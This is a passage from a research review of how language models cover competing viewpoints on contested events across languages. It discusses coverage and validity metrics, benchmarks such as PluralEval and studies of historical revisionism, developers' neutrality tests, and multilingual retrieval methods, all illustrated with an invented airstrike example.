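A new survey for every model would be expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict people's ratings on the 15 political questions. They report a rank correlation of 0.88 between the models' scores from human ratings and from predicted ones. But they replaced the human ratings for only one model at a time, so in every comparison the other seven scores still came from human ratings. Ranking all eight models by the predicted scores listed in the article gives a correlation of only 0.26 with the human ranking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranks seventh by human ratings and first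 by Gemini's. Most of the prediction errors are small, but the human scores are also close together, ranging from 0.22 to 0.36. The automated version therefore can't yet replace the survey for ranking models.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues also report that models with higher coverage tended to seem more politically slanted to raters in an earlier study. This is plausible, because a bland, centrist answer can seem neutral while leaving out minority views. But the correlation of −0.41 comes from seven models, and a conventional 95% interval would run from about −0.89 to 0.50, so the data are compatible with no relationship.

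### Matching an answer with a crowd's opinions

*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) presents PluralEval, which needs no new survey. It builds its reference sets from about 1,200 English-language Reddit discussions in forums on economics, politics and personal conduct. The method breaks each comment into single opinions, groups similar opinions and summarizes each group as one viewpoint. A language model then judges whether the tested model's text implies each viewpoint.

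The researchers asked models to list several opinions on a topic, so their results show what a model can list on request. An ordinary answer may contain fewer viewpoints. In these tests, Mundada and colleagues found that coverage fell when the user revealed a belief. If the same happens with contested events, a user who mentions supporting one side will get fewer accounts from the other sides.

The matching step is the least reliable part of the method. Two people checked 100 of the language model's decisions and agreed with 80% of them. Half of the sampled decisions were matches and half were non-matches, so random guessing would have agreed with the two people about half the time. Most of the errors were false matches between subtly different opinions on the same topic. If all 20 errors were false matches, 20 of the 50 matches the model accepted were wrong.

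Mundada and colleagues argue that this leniency affects all models and so doesn't distort comparisons between them. That may be too optimistic, because leniency helps vague answers most. An answer stating that "weapons were reportedly stored in the area" might get credit for the residents' account, although it doesn't mention both armies sharing the market.

OvertonBench and PluralEval can also give different results for a clear sentence. "Some residents wrongly blame both armies" states the residents' viewpoint, so a text-matching method would probably count it, though the residents would be unlikely to give it a 4. But people may feel represented only by an answer that agrees with them, and no single answer can agree with every side. Text matching is closer to coverage as defined here, while people's ratings also reflect how the answer treats their views.

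### Why coverage needs a second score

Coverage has no penalty for invented views, so a model can raise its score by guessing. Wu and Bodhwani therefore pair it with validity, the share of the answer's viewpoints that are in the reference set:

validity = (viewpoints in both the answer and the reference set) / (viewpoints in the answer)

Suppose a model has found the A, B and UN accounts of the strike but not the residents' documents. It adds ten guesses about what happened, including that both armies stored weapons in the market. That guess raises coverage from 0.75 to 1.00. But only four of the answer's 13 viewpoints are now in the reference set, so its validity falls from 1.00 to 0.31. A reader could not tell the lucky guess from the other nine.

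Yang, Wenger and So (*Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, 2026) found a mild version of this trade-off in creative tasks. They asked five small models for unusual uses of everyday objects and compared their answers with people's. When they made the models' word choice more random, average coverage of the human ideas rose from 0.21 to 0.50, while the share of model ideas that resembled any human idea fell from 0.97 to 0.92.

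Yang and colleagues also measured how well a second, equally large sample of people covered the first sample's ideas, and the result was 0.89. This is a more realistic standard than 1.00, since one group of people won't think of everything another group does. The models fell furthest short on the most unusual human ideas. For a contested event, a comparable standard might be the coverage an experienced reporter achieves in the same number of words.

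Both scores depend on how evaluators match claims to viewpoints. An answer that repeats the A account in three different wordings could count as three valid claims, so evaluators have to merge duplicates first. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026), which uses coverage as a training reward, prevents repeated matches by pairing claims and viewpoints one to one. It accepts a pair only if each is the other's best match, then removes both before looking for the next pair. One-to-one matching works only if the answer has been split finely enough. "Reports disagree on whether the strike hit a depot or a market" mentions two viewpoints, but would get credit for only one if it were left as a single claim.

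### How an answer can favor one side at equal coverage

The following answer covers the same three viewpoints as the earlier one and also scores 0.75, but it presents the attacker's version of the strike as fact: "The strike hit a weapons depot and killed 12 fighters and no civilians. Officials from the attacked state claim it hit a market and killed 40 civilians. The United Nations counted at least 31 dead, 19 of them civilians, and nobody has determined the target."

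Four simple scores can show the difference:

- **Space** is the share of the answer's words that each viewpoint gets.
- **Order** runs from 1 for the first viewpoint to 0 for the last. If a model has no preferred order, each viewpoint will average about 0.5 over many answers.
- **Attribution** is the share of a viewpoint's claims that the answer assigns to a source.
- **Hedging** is the share of its claims that carry a word expressing doubt, such as "claim" or "allegedly".

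| | A account | B account | UN account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 29% | 31% | 40% |
| Order | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Attribution | 0 of 3 claims | 2 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| Hedging | 0 of 3 claims | 2 of 2 | 0 of 3 |

The A account gets the least space but benefits from the other three. Someone who audited the answer only by counting words would conclude that it slightly disadvantages the attacker.

Equal hedging scores are not always the right target. The United Nations count rules out the A account's death toll but not the B account's, so if either account needs hedging, it is the A account, which has none. Hedging scores are therefore most useful alongside a fact check.

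Measuring how much space each viewpoint gets across many answers can also reveal viewpoints that appear, but too rarely. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (Majer, Šnajder and Tutek, 2026) compared book reviews written by people and by models. Some models covered nearly the full range of perspectives in the human reviews, but the rarer perspectives still made up too small a share of what the models wrote.

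### Rival inventors in twelve languages

*Same question, different history* measured a simple form of coverage in real disputes by checking which rival inventors an answer names. In June 2026, the study asked 11 models in 12 languages about 21 inventions and discoveries that more than one nation claims. Of the 75,896 answers, 60.5% presented the question of credit as open, and 34.9% named a main inventor but mentioned a rival or a dispute. The other 4.6% credited one claimant as settled fact and named nobody else.

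When the question asked only who invented something, 11.2% of answers gave one claimant as settled fact, compared with 3.1% when it named two claimants and asked which was the inventor. Part of this difference may come from the model repeating names it was given. The 4.6% average probably understates the rate for users who have never heard of the rival claimant, because they can only ask the open question, and open questions made up less than a fifth of the test.

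Answers that named only one inventor were concentrated in a few disputes.

| Dispute | Answers giving one claimant as settled fact |
|---|---|
| Insulin | 23.6% |
| Liquid-fuel rocket | 16.2% |
| Airplane | 10.0% |
| Telephone | 1.7% |
| Radio | 0.8% |
| Calculus | 0.0% |

In each of the first three, the best-known claimant is from the English-speaking world and has rivals from elsewhere. For insulin, the Canadian Frederick Banting is better known than the Romanian Nicolae Paulescu.

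The language of the question affected which rivals appeared.

| Claimant | Named when asked in the claimant's language | Named when asked in other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander Popov, radio (Russian) | 85% | 48% |
| Bi Sheng, printing (Chinese) | 98% | 79% |
| Alberto Santos-Dumont, airplane (Portuguese) | 81% | 66% |
| The Wright brothers, airplane (English) | 99% | 98% |

Across all the disputes, asking in a claimant's language raised the odds of naming that claimant by about 80%. The increase was about 49% for claimants whose languages use the Latin alphabet, so difficulty recognizing names in other scripts can't explain the whole effect.

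An answer can acknowledge a dispute without covering every side of it. On the invention of radio, fewer than 1% of answers presented a single inventor as settled, but about half of the answers in languages other than Russian left out Popov. Those answers could still acknowledge the dispute by naming some other rival.

Language models coded all the answers, and nobody has checked the codes against human judgements. Two models agreed on 98.4% of decisions about whether an answer named a given claimant, but on only 79.1% when they also had to decide whether the answer favored one claimant or left the credit open. Whether an answer mentions something is evidently easier to score than how much the answer emphasizes it, and a person's name is easier to match than an opinion about who caused a war.

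Models may also acknowledge famous disputes more readily than obscure ones. In *Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?*, Fane and Surdeanu tested four models on 1,139 disputed claims from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They found that no model reliably acknowledged the disputes and that, on balance, extra reasoning made the models worse at it.

### Summaries of several news articles

A model that summarizes news is given the accounts, so an omission can't be due to a failed search. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compares summaries by people with summaries by five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. One of its five datasets, DiverseSumm, contains sets of news articles from several sources. The others include long documents, science news and European Union legislation.

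Without knowing who wrote each summary, human evaluators ranked the human-written one above a given model's in 66% to 90% of cases. On five-point scales, people's summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for informativeness and faithfulness to the source, while summaries by GPT and Claude scored slightly higher than people's for coherence. A reader could therefore find a model's summary smoother without noticing that it contains less information.

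These figures combine all five datasets, so they don't show how large the gap is for news. Another test with newly written human summaries offers some evidence, because the human advantage in informativeness and faithfulness grew on every dataset, including DiverseSumm. But informativeness is not the same as viewpoint coverage, since a summary of the strike could describe the depot in detail and never mention the market.

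Liu and colleagues also found that models follow the order of the source text more closely than people do. If this holds when a chatbot writes from search results, the search system's ranking may determine whose version the reader reads first. An auditor could test this by giving the model the same documents in several orders and comparing the order scores.

### Who compiles the reference set

A reference set built only from the English documents about the invented strike would have one entry, the United Nations account. If English reporters had also quoted officials from both states, the set would have three entries. The table shows how two answers score against each version of the set.

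| Reference set | Answer with the UN account only | Answer with all four accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Sources in all four languages (4 viewpoints) | Coverage 0.25, validity 1.00 | Coverage 1.00, validity 1.00 |
| English sources that quote both states (3) | Coverage 0.33, validity 1.00 | Coverage 1.00, validity 0.75 |
| English sources with the UN account only (1) | Coverage 1.00, validity 1.00 | Coverage 1.00, validity 0.25 |

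With an English-only reference list, including the residents' account does not improve an answer's coverage and lowers its validity, because the evaluators treat that account as invented. In the last row, the answer that omits three of the four communities gets perfect scores. Validity is therefore a useful safeguard only when the reference list is reasonably complete.

Existing tests are poorly suited to this problem. OvertonBench takes its viewpoints from English-speaking Americans. PluralEval takes them from Reddit, whose users are disproportionately male, and Mundada and colleagues say their results should be read as specific to that platform. Of the 70 works Wu and Bodhwani reviewed, only four met their criteria for measuring coverage of human-supported viewpoints. All four used a general population, with no separate reference sets for different countries or social groups.

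Clustering can leave out a small community's viewpoint even when its documents are in the collection. The method that Majer and colleagues used on book reviews discards sentences that don't belong to any recognized cluster. If only two of a hundred documents come from the residents, this method could discard their sentences as noise and leave their viewpoint out of the reference set.

*Same question, different history* avoided some of these problems by fixing its selection rule before collecting any answers. Each dispute had to have claimants from at least two nations and at least one peer-reviewed source. That rule helps prevent choosing disputes to fit a result, but it would exclude disputes that no scholar has studied yet, such as one over a strike that happened last week.

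To list the viewpoints on a contested event, compilers would need to search in every language of the communities involved and have speakers of each language identify the positions. They would record a source for every viewpoint and finalize the list before seeing any model's answers. Which of those viewpoints an answer should include is a separate question.

Auditors should also report, for each query language, how often answers include each viewpoint. An average coverage of 0.75 could mean that every viewpoint appears in three quarters of the answers, or that three of the four viewpoints always appear and the residents' account never does.

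## What a fair account of a contested event should require

Someone who has listed every viewpoint still has to decide how much space each should get and whether every reader should get the same answer. Encyclopedia editors, broadcasters and AI developers work to different standards. The main candidate standards are the same account in every language, an account fitted to the reader's community, equal space for each side, and space in proportion to evidence. These lead to quite different answers about the invented strike.

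### The same account in every language

Whether a strike hit a depot does not depend on the reader's language, so a fair account should give the same answer in every language. People on opposite sides of a border can hardly argue about a war if they start from different death tolls, and a company that gives them different tolls is deciding what each side gets to know. In its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) says more generally that they should ignore irrelevant details and apply the same standards to similar cases. In OpenAI's example, a proof of the Pythagorean theorem deserves the same grade whether the student's name is Mike or Maria. The language in which someone asks about a death toll is arguably just as irrelevant.

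Under this standard, the model would write one answer and translate it for everyone: "The strike killed at least 31 people, 19 of them civilians, according to the United Nations. Nobody has determined the target." Both sentences are accurate, but somebody has to choose the master version, and with 70 of the hundred documents in English, it would probably come from English. No reader would then see the residents' explanation, including those who ask in C and might otherwise have received it from a search in their own language. Any error would also reach everyone, and readers would have no differing version in another language to help them notice it.

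Requiring accounts to match across languages is easier to defend for facts than for whole texts, since local readers need less background than readers abroad. A reasonable standard would therefore require the same facts and the same list of disputed claims in every language, but let the background and wording vary.

### An account fitted to the reader's community

The best argument for adaptation concerns judgements. Societies differ on politics and morality, so a model that gives everyone the judgements common in one society imposes them on the others. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can judge the values expressed in 4,750 questions and answers in 14 languages. For issues without an agreed position, one of its criteria is whether an answer respects local laws and cultural feelings. To show why this criterion is needed, the researchers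 had Gemini play people from ten countries and judge 500 answers as appropriate or inappropriate. The German and Russian characters agreed on fewer than 70% of the answers, and so did the French and Russian ones. One model played every part, so this is weak evidence of how much real Germans and Russians disagree.

OpenAI's Model Spec includes two sample answers about the jirga, a traditional council of elders in Afghanistan and Pakistan. The approved answer explains why people value jirgas and mentions criticism of their rulings. The rejected one recommends replacing them with modern courts.

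If a model fully adapted its account of the strike to the reader's language, readers of A and readers of B would each get the account in their own side's press. Where a government controls that press, the government would in effect write the model's answer.

The query language is also poor evidence of the user's community, since exiles from the attacking state ask in A too. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish following a perspective that the user specifies from covering the range of views that people hold. A user specifies a perspective by asking how the strike looks to the attacking state, but not just by typing in A. They also warn that a model can reproduce a country's dominant norm and overlook substantial disagreement within the country.

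Requiring answers to respect local law can make a fair answer impossible. Chen and colleagues also require an answer on an open issue to include every important perspective, and an answer that fails any one criterion fails the whole test. If the attacking state made it a crime to repeat the other side's account of its strikes, no answer in A could pass.

### Equal space for each side

Treating opposing views equally doesn't require anyone to decide who is right, which many people would not trust an AI company to do. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes training Claude to treat political viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and rigor. A model that defends one position at length and gives the opposing one a single sentence does badly on Anthropic's test. Equal treatment suits a question such as whether to raise taxes, on which informed people disagree partly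 because they want different things.

Anthropic also wants answers to be accurate, so it is not proposing equal space for every factual claim. But a model that applied the idea mechanically to the strike might write: "The attacking state says the strike hit a depot and killed 12 fighters. The attacked state says it hit a market and killed 40 civilians." A reader who splits the difference would get 26 deaths, fewer than the 31 the United Nations has already counted. This is false balance, which makes a refuted claim seem still unsettled. It also rewards exaggeration, because the midpoint would drop to 20 if the attacking state now announced that nobody had died.

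The result also depends on what counts as a side. The two-sentence answer counts only governments as sides, so it leaves out the United Nations and the residents. If the attacking state's army, foreign ministry and state broadcaster each counted as a side, along with the other three parties, that state's position would fill half the answer. Treating the attacking state as just another side also obscures the fact that its army knows what it aimed at and has a reason to withhold or misstate it.

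### Space in proportion to evidence

Wikipedia's neutrality policy requires editors to give each significant view its due weight, which is space in proportion to its prominence in reliable published sources, rather than equal space. British broadcasters follow a related standard called due impartiality. In a 2011 policy on science reporting, the BBC's governing body warned that presenting an opposing view without regard to its weight can make a subject look more controversial than it is. OpenAI wants its models to give views attention according to both "acceptance and evidential support".

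Prominence, acceptance and evidence can favor different accounts. Most people in the attacking state may accept the figure of 12 dead, although the United Nations count rules it out. If a model measures prominence by counting documents, the largest publisher's account gets the most space. A 150-word answer about the strike would then give 105 words to the United Nations account, 30 to the attacker's, 12 to the attacked side's and three to the residents'.

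Wikipedia's policy counts only sources with a reputation for accuracy, so twenty outlets that repeat a ministry's statement might carry no weight. But it would probably also exclude the residents' two documents, which could be a blog post and a local newsletter. Editors leave out the views of tiny minorities, even if those views are true and an editor could prove it. This is a sensible rule for volunteers who can't inspect a bomb site, and a chatbot can't inspect one either. A community without its own press, though, has to wait for someone else to report its account. The policy also doesn't guarantee the same result in every language, as the Romanian and Hungarian articles on the Battle of Posada show.

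A model could instead weigh the evidence directly. It would open with the United Nations count, point out that the attacker's toll is too low, and include all three accounts of the target, because nobody has determined what the target was. It would spend a full sentence on the residents, since they may have seen what was in the market. This seems the best of the four standards for facts, but it gives a lot of power to whoever weighs the evidence. It also offers little guidance on blame, because no investigation could establish how much space an answer should give the view that both armies are responsible.

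### Where plural accounts have to give way

Some disputes exist only because a government denies what happened. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook et al., 2026) collects 500 events from 45 countries and regions. For each, it presents a factual account based on mainstream scholarship and a revisionist one that a government or movement has promoted. In the Kyshtym disaster of 1957, for example, a tank of radioactive waste exploded in the Soviet Union and contaminated villages. Soviet officials kept silent or called it a small industrial accident. An answer that gave both versions equal space would be wrong, even though a state backed one of them. A fair answer should tell the reader about the denial, but as something officials did rather than as a second description of the explosion.

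The researchers asked five mid-sized models for 11 kinds of text on each event, including fact checks, museum labels and social media posts. Three other models judged, by majority vote, whether each text was closer to the factual account.

| Model | Texts that failed, neutral request | Texts that failed, request for the revisionist version |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 10.6% | 83.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 11.5% | 80.7% |
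| Qwen3 32B | 13.9% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 (32B version) | 21.4% | 96.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 31.6% | 96.9% |

When the request was neutral, only 0.8% to 4.2% of failures, depending on the model, endorsed the revisionist account outright. More often the text left out or softened the worst facts, which Ortu and colleagues call sanitization. Their example is describing a genocide as "population displacement during conflict". Sanitization made up 54.5% of GPT-4.1 mini's failures. Grok 3 mini's most common failure was false balance, which made up 44.7% of its failures, or very roughly one in twenty of all its texts.

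Sanitized and falsely balanced texts need different corrections. A sanitized text omits a fact, so adding that fact can repair it. A falsely balanced text already contains both accounts but doesn't state which one the evidence supports. A rule that only required models to include more viewpoints would not fix this and could make it worse.

The rates are approximate. The judges sometimes rated a text "mostly factual" after classing it as a failure, including in about a quarter of Qwen's cases. They chose the same point on the four-point scale only 59% of the time. Some of the false balance was also requested, because one kind of text was a set of debate arguments.

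The high failure rates in the last column are harder to interpret, because the user asked for one side. Ortu and colleagues treat complying with such requests as a serious weakness. OpenAI wants its models to argue for almost any position on request, and its approved examples include a case for Stalin as a good leader, though that example opens with the fact that his regime was responsible for millions of deaths. Keeping the central facts in a one-sided text would go a long way toward satisfying both positions. Those facts matter most in something like a social media post, whose readers won't know what the user asked for.

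The study can't settle which facts are established, because its references are open to question. No historian took part, most sources were English-language or Western academic work, and seven countries account for 84.2% of the events. The researchers acknowledge the first two limits and leave tests in several languages to future work. Each event also has exactly two versions, so a third account like the residents' can't be included.

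Chen and colleagues address the same problem by sorting issues before judging answers. On a "consensus" issue, an answer fails if it departs from the established position, excuses misconduct or selects facts to steer the reader. On a "pluralism" issue, it fails if it omits a perspective or promotes only one. The distinction is useful, but most contested events raise both kinds of question, so each claim has to be sorted separately. In the case of the strike, the minimum death toll is settled, the target is unresolved, and blame is partly a matter of values.

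Their definition of consensus is also risky because it requires broad agreement only within a scope, which can be a single region. If annotators treated the strike as a regional issue within the attacking state, where everyone publicly agrees about the depot, that state's version could become the correct answer.

Evidence is a safer test of a claim than agreement. One could treat a claim as established if the evidence comes from someone without a stake in the answer, others can check it, and the claim survives the objections that the parties have published in their own languages. Neither a denial nor official insistence would be enough to change the result. The United Nations count would pass if its investigators had published their method and no party had shown a serious flaw in it.

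### What developers promise and what they test

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published standards for political questions. Besides training, Anthropic uses a system prompt, a set of instructions that accompanies every conversation. These instructions tell Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions and to use neutral terms, according to *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating* (Roytburg, 2025). Claude should also be able to pass an "Ideological Turing Test", which means describing a view so well that people who hold it would take the description for their own. This would be a good and demanding test for the residents' account.

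OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) lists five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's political view
- amplifying that view
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering one side selectively when several legitimate views exist
- refusing a political question without a good reason

The fourth is closest to the omissions found in accounts of contested events. OpenAI also holds that a model's objectivity should not change with the slant of the question. It tested this by asking about each topic in five versions, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. The same rule could easily extend to the language in which a question is asked.

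*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) also describes a broader OpenAI test, designed to measure how well models follow the whole Model Spec.

| Test | Questions | Result | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, even-handedness (April 2026) | Prompts from across the political spectrum | 95% for Claude Opus 4.7, 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Not stated |
| OpenAI, political bias (October 2025) | About 500 on 100 topics | GPT-5 models about 30% less biased than earlier ones | US English; mentions early results elsewhere |
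| OpenAI, Model Spec (March 2026) | 596 on all text-related policies | From 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking | Not stated |

None of these publications reports a score for a language other than English. OpenAI writes that its early results show the same main kinds of bias across regions, and infers that its method generalizes globally. But the same five kinds of bias could appear in other regions and be more common there. A model could also do well on the test in both Russian and Ukrainian and still give different accounts of the same battle.

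The choice of questions also limits these tests. OpenAI took its topics from US party platforms and from cultural issues such as parenting. It also excluded web search, which can determine which accounts reach the model. Anyone could translate Anthropic's published method and data into Arabic to test how Claude discusses the same issues in that language, but this probably wouldn't test how it describes a war between the neighbors of two Arabic-speaking communities.

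OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most responses have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in a thousand concerned politics, nearly a tenth of those could show bias and the estimate would still be correct.

OpenAI used GPT-5 Thinking as the grader in both of its tests, and that model got the best score on the Model Spec, so the grading may be biased toward the model's own answers. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously. Their 596 prompts cover 225 separate points, on average fewer than three prompts for each.

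In November 2025, Anthropic tested models from different companies. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Roytburg gives 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, while Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) gives 95%. Anthropic acknowledged at the time that political bias has no agreed definition or measure, so a small difference between companies means little.

Governments also have an interest in how neutrality is defined. In July 2025, President Trump barred US federal agencies from buying AI systems that sacrifice accuracy to "ideological agendas". Anthropic says it began training for even-handedness in early 2024, before that order. Still, the US government is a party to many international disputes, and as a customer it can now influence what developers treat as neutral.

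Developers keep changing their standards. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list an August 2026 update to the Model Spec that clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises. This matters for contested events because a question such as "Why did they bomb the market?" presupposes one side's account of the target.

### Five requirements that an auditor could test

No single standard works for every part of an answer, but parts of several standards combine into five requirements. In the table, "widely agreed" means that Wikipedia's policy and the developers' standards support the principle, even if governments at war would not accept it.

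| Requirement | Possible test | Status |
|---|---|---|
| State the same established facts in every language | Fix a list of facts in advance and check every answer against it | Widely agreed |
| Attribute disputed claims to the people who make them | Count the disputed claims that an answer states as fact | Widely agreed |
| Include the main viewpoints, whatever their language | Compare answers with a reference set compiled in all relevant languages | Contested value judgement |
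| Weigh accounts by evidence, not by number of documents | Add copies of one account to the search results and see whether the answer changes | Widely agreed for facts, contested for blame |
| Disclose gaps in the sources | Remove all documents in one language and see whether the answer mentions the gap | Few objections in principle, but not yet a common rule |

An answer about the invented strike that meets all five might read:

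"A United Nations count found at least 31 dead, 19 of them civilians. This contradicts the attacking state's report of 12 dead, all fighters, but doesn't rule out the attacked state's figure of 40. Nobody has determined what the target was. The attacking state says it was a weapons depot, and the attacked state says it was a market. Some residents blame both armies, saying both stored weapons in the market. No investigator has confirmed the residents' account, and only two of the reports found are in their language."

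A fair account should state the same established facts in every language. A death toll doesn't depend on who asks, and a shared set of facts lets people on both sides challenge their own governments. The most serious objection is that somebody has to decide which facts are established. The bodies with the resources to investigate are often international or Western, and a state may regard them as partisan. An auditor can reduce this problem, but not remove it, by keeping the list of established facts short and publishing the evidence for each one. The requirement also conflicts with adapting to local law, because a developer that obeys every censor can't state the same facts everywhere.

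Readers can judge a claim better when they know who makes it and what that party stands to gain, but attribution can also mislead. "The attacking state says 12 people died" is true, but on its own it presents a refuted number as one opinion among several. "The attacked state says civilians died" casts doubt on something the United Nations has confirmed. So an account should attribute only claims that are in dispute, or also state what the evidence shows. The choice of verb matters too, and Wikipedia's policy advises editors to prefer "said" to "claimed". In a small town, naming the author of an unpopular account could put that person in danger, so it may be better to write only "some residents".

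A fair account should include the main viewpoints on an event, whatever language they are published in. A document's language has no bearing on whether it is true, and the people closest to an event often publish in a small language, as the town's residents do. But any group could publish two documents and demand to be included, and propagandists would do so. Wikipedia's policy would leave out a view with so little support until it became more prominent. A compromise is to include a viewpoint if an identifiable group holds it, the event directly affected that group, and a reader can check the source. The residents would qualify, but an anonymous website invented for the purpose would not. The second condition gives affected people a claim to space that they would not have under a rule based on prominence, and whether they deserve it is a question of values that measurement can't settle.

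A fair account should weight claims by evidence, and copies of a report add almost no evidence. If a reporter is twice as likely to describe a depot when there was one as when there wasn't, one report doubles the odds that the depot existed. Twenty independent reports multiply those odds by 2²⁰, about a million, but twenty copies of one report still only double them. Likewise, the seventy English reports of a single United Nations count add almost nothing to the count itself, although that count may be very good evidence.

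A document count has the advantage that anyone can repeat it. A judgement of evidence depends on the judge, and a model may rate an account as credible mainly because similar text was common in its training. Evidence gives only partial guidance on blame, and OpenAI's other criterion, acceptance, should count for more there. A reader who wants to understand the war needs to know what most people in the attacking state believe about it, even if their reasons are poor.

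A fair account should disclose gaps in its sources. Readers can't notice that an account is missing if they have never heard of it, and disclosure at least tells them where to look. OpenAI's August 2026 update to the Model Spec added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits", which suggests that the general idea is uncontroversial, but it is hard to put into practice. A model can report that a search returned nothing in C only if it has worked out that people in the town speak C, and it can't describe what the missing documents contain. For the parts of an answer that come from training, there is no list of documents to check, so any disclosure would have to be general. Readers would soon learn to skip a general warning repeated under every answer.

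## Methods for bringing more languages into an answer

Developers can bring more languages into an answer by changing the search, the writing instructions, the model or the page the reader sees. Nearly all the methods below improved the score their designers chose, but few of those scores concern contested events.

### Searching each language separately

The simplest method is to translate the question into every relevant language, search in each, and reserve places for each language in the results. In the invented strike example, ten documents drawn at random would include neither of the two C-language documents 81% of the time. Reserving two of the ten places for each language would always include both. English would then get two to four places instead of an average of seven.

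The extra searches and translations are easy to run, but deciding which languages are relevant is harder. For a disputed territory, Li and colleagues could use the languages of the known claimants, but a chatbot asked about the strike would have to work out that some residents speak C.

Li and colleagues scored such searches for consistency but did not measure coverage, the number of claimants' views that each search method passes to the model. A researcher could measure it with their collection, which labels 19,916 pairs of questions and passages by relevance and by the viewpoint of the passage.

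*Improving Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Language Models through Dialectic Reasoning Argumentations* (2025) has the model reason through arguments from the retrieved documents before answering. A small test with GPT-4o used questions about disputed territories, but it scored answers by how often they matched the country in control, so a model that always named that country would get a perfect score.

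### DELTA: one query in two languages

Park and colleagues designed DELTA to use the tendency they had measured, that search favors passages in the question's own language. DELTA combines several texts into a single query:

- an English translation of the question
- the original question
- the likely page title, in English and in the local language
- other names for the same person, place or thing
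- a short hint about the region

A language model writes the parts of the search query and estimates whether the question belongs to a particular culture. If the model's confidence in a cultural link is high, the query includes the local-language question two or three times and the English version once. Otherwise, it includes the English version twice. Repeating a text gives it more influence on the vector that the search compares with each passage.

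The table averages the published scores (out of 100) for seven languages other than English.

| Model writing the answer | Original question | English translation | DELTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 48.6 | 58.8 | 62.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.7 | 52.8 | 56.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 58.0 |

Translating the question into English accounted for most of the improvement. DELTA added about three or four points and ran no slower than ordinary search. For questions already in English, it lowered scores by 0.9 to 6.2 points because the query then mostly repeats itself.

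These results provide little evidence about viewpoints. In 1,235 of 16,828 cases, DELTA found an answer page that a search with the English translation had missed, and Park and colleagues attribute this to a better match with English pages. DELTA might therefore help a C speaker find the United Nations count, but there is no evidence that it would help an English speaker find the residents' account. DELTA also has the model choose one local language for each question, which could favor one side when the question is about a town on a disputed border.

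### LAURA: ranking passages by usefulness

Wang and colleagues tried to correct the reranker, which tends to promote passages in English and in the query language. Their method, LAURA, trains it on whether a passage leads to a correct answer:

1. A search returns 100 passages for a training question, and the existing reranker picks up to five in each language.
2. Four language models answer the question from these passages. The passages in the language that gives the best answers stay, or those in several languages if there is a tie.
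3. The models answer again from each remaining passage alone. A passage counts as useful if the answers score at least 0.8 out of 1 on average.
4. The reranker learns to place useful passages above the others.

This produced 18,360 pairs of questions and useful passages. After training, the reranker chose fewer passages in English and the query language, and answers improved by 1.0 to 2.1 points. One common reranker gained 1.0 point of an estimated 14.7 available from better selection, though that estimate is generous. Retraining the same reranker on its own top choices, or on ordinary multilingual search data, brought no gain, so the usefulness labels seem to matter. Nearly all the computation happens before deployment, when four models have to answer each training question many times.

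LAURA needs a correct answer to define which passages are useful. If the trainers entered the United Nations count as the correct answer to a question about the strike, LAURA would treat a passage in language C about weapons in the market as useless. Trainers could instead reward a passage for adding a viewpoint that the other passages lack, but they would need a reference set for every training question.

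DELTA and LAURA were both scored on factual questions with short answers, such as who played a film role, so their effect on viewpoints is unknown.

### Summarizing each side before merging

When a model writes from all its sources at once, the accounts with the most documents can leave little room for the others. If it summarizes each side separately first, every account is included before the model combines them. *AutoJourn* (Ghosh, Mosharafa and Groh, 2026) applies this approach to news. The system takes a Reddit discussion and has GPT-4o list opinions that agree or disagree with a statement. It then summarizes each group, merges the two summaries and can expand the result into an article.

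Ghosh and colleagues' evaluation doesn't show whether the merged summary preserves both sides. They measured how much the listed opinions differed from one another, and their system scored higher than the models in an earlier study. The score fell slightly when GPT-4o also received supporting documents. That may have been an improvement, since an unusual opinion raises the score even if nobody in the discussion holds it. The only scores they publish for the summaries come from Grammarly, a writing checker, which gave the merged version 85.7 and the two summaries placed side by side 88.1.

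Sorting opinions into "agree" and "disagree" would also fail for the strike. The A account supports the statement that the strike hit a weapons depot, and the B account contradicts it. The residents partly agree with both accounts, and the United Nations takes no position. Summarizing each viewpoint separately would solve this, but it would require writing four summaries and merging them. AutoJourn's merging instruction would also need to change, because it calls for equal representation even for a death toll that the evidence rules out.

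AutoJourn can also rewrite sentences that a classifier flags as biased. In one example it shortened "these contentious dynamics" to "these dynamics", which removed the information that people disagreed. The rewriting lowered the classifier's bias scores by up to 92%, but deleting an uncomfortable fact might also lower them.

### Asking the model to report conflicts

The easiest fix to apply when a model writes its answer is an extra instruction. In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) tested simple debiasing instructions on historical events that the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China describe differently. The instructions had only a limited effect on which country's account the models favored.

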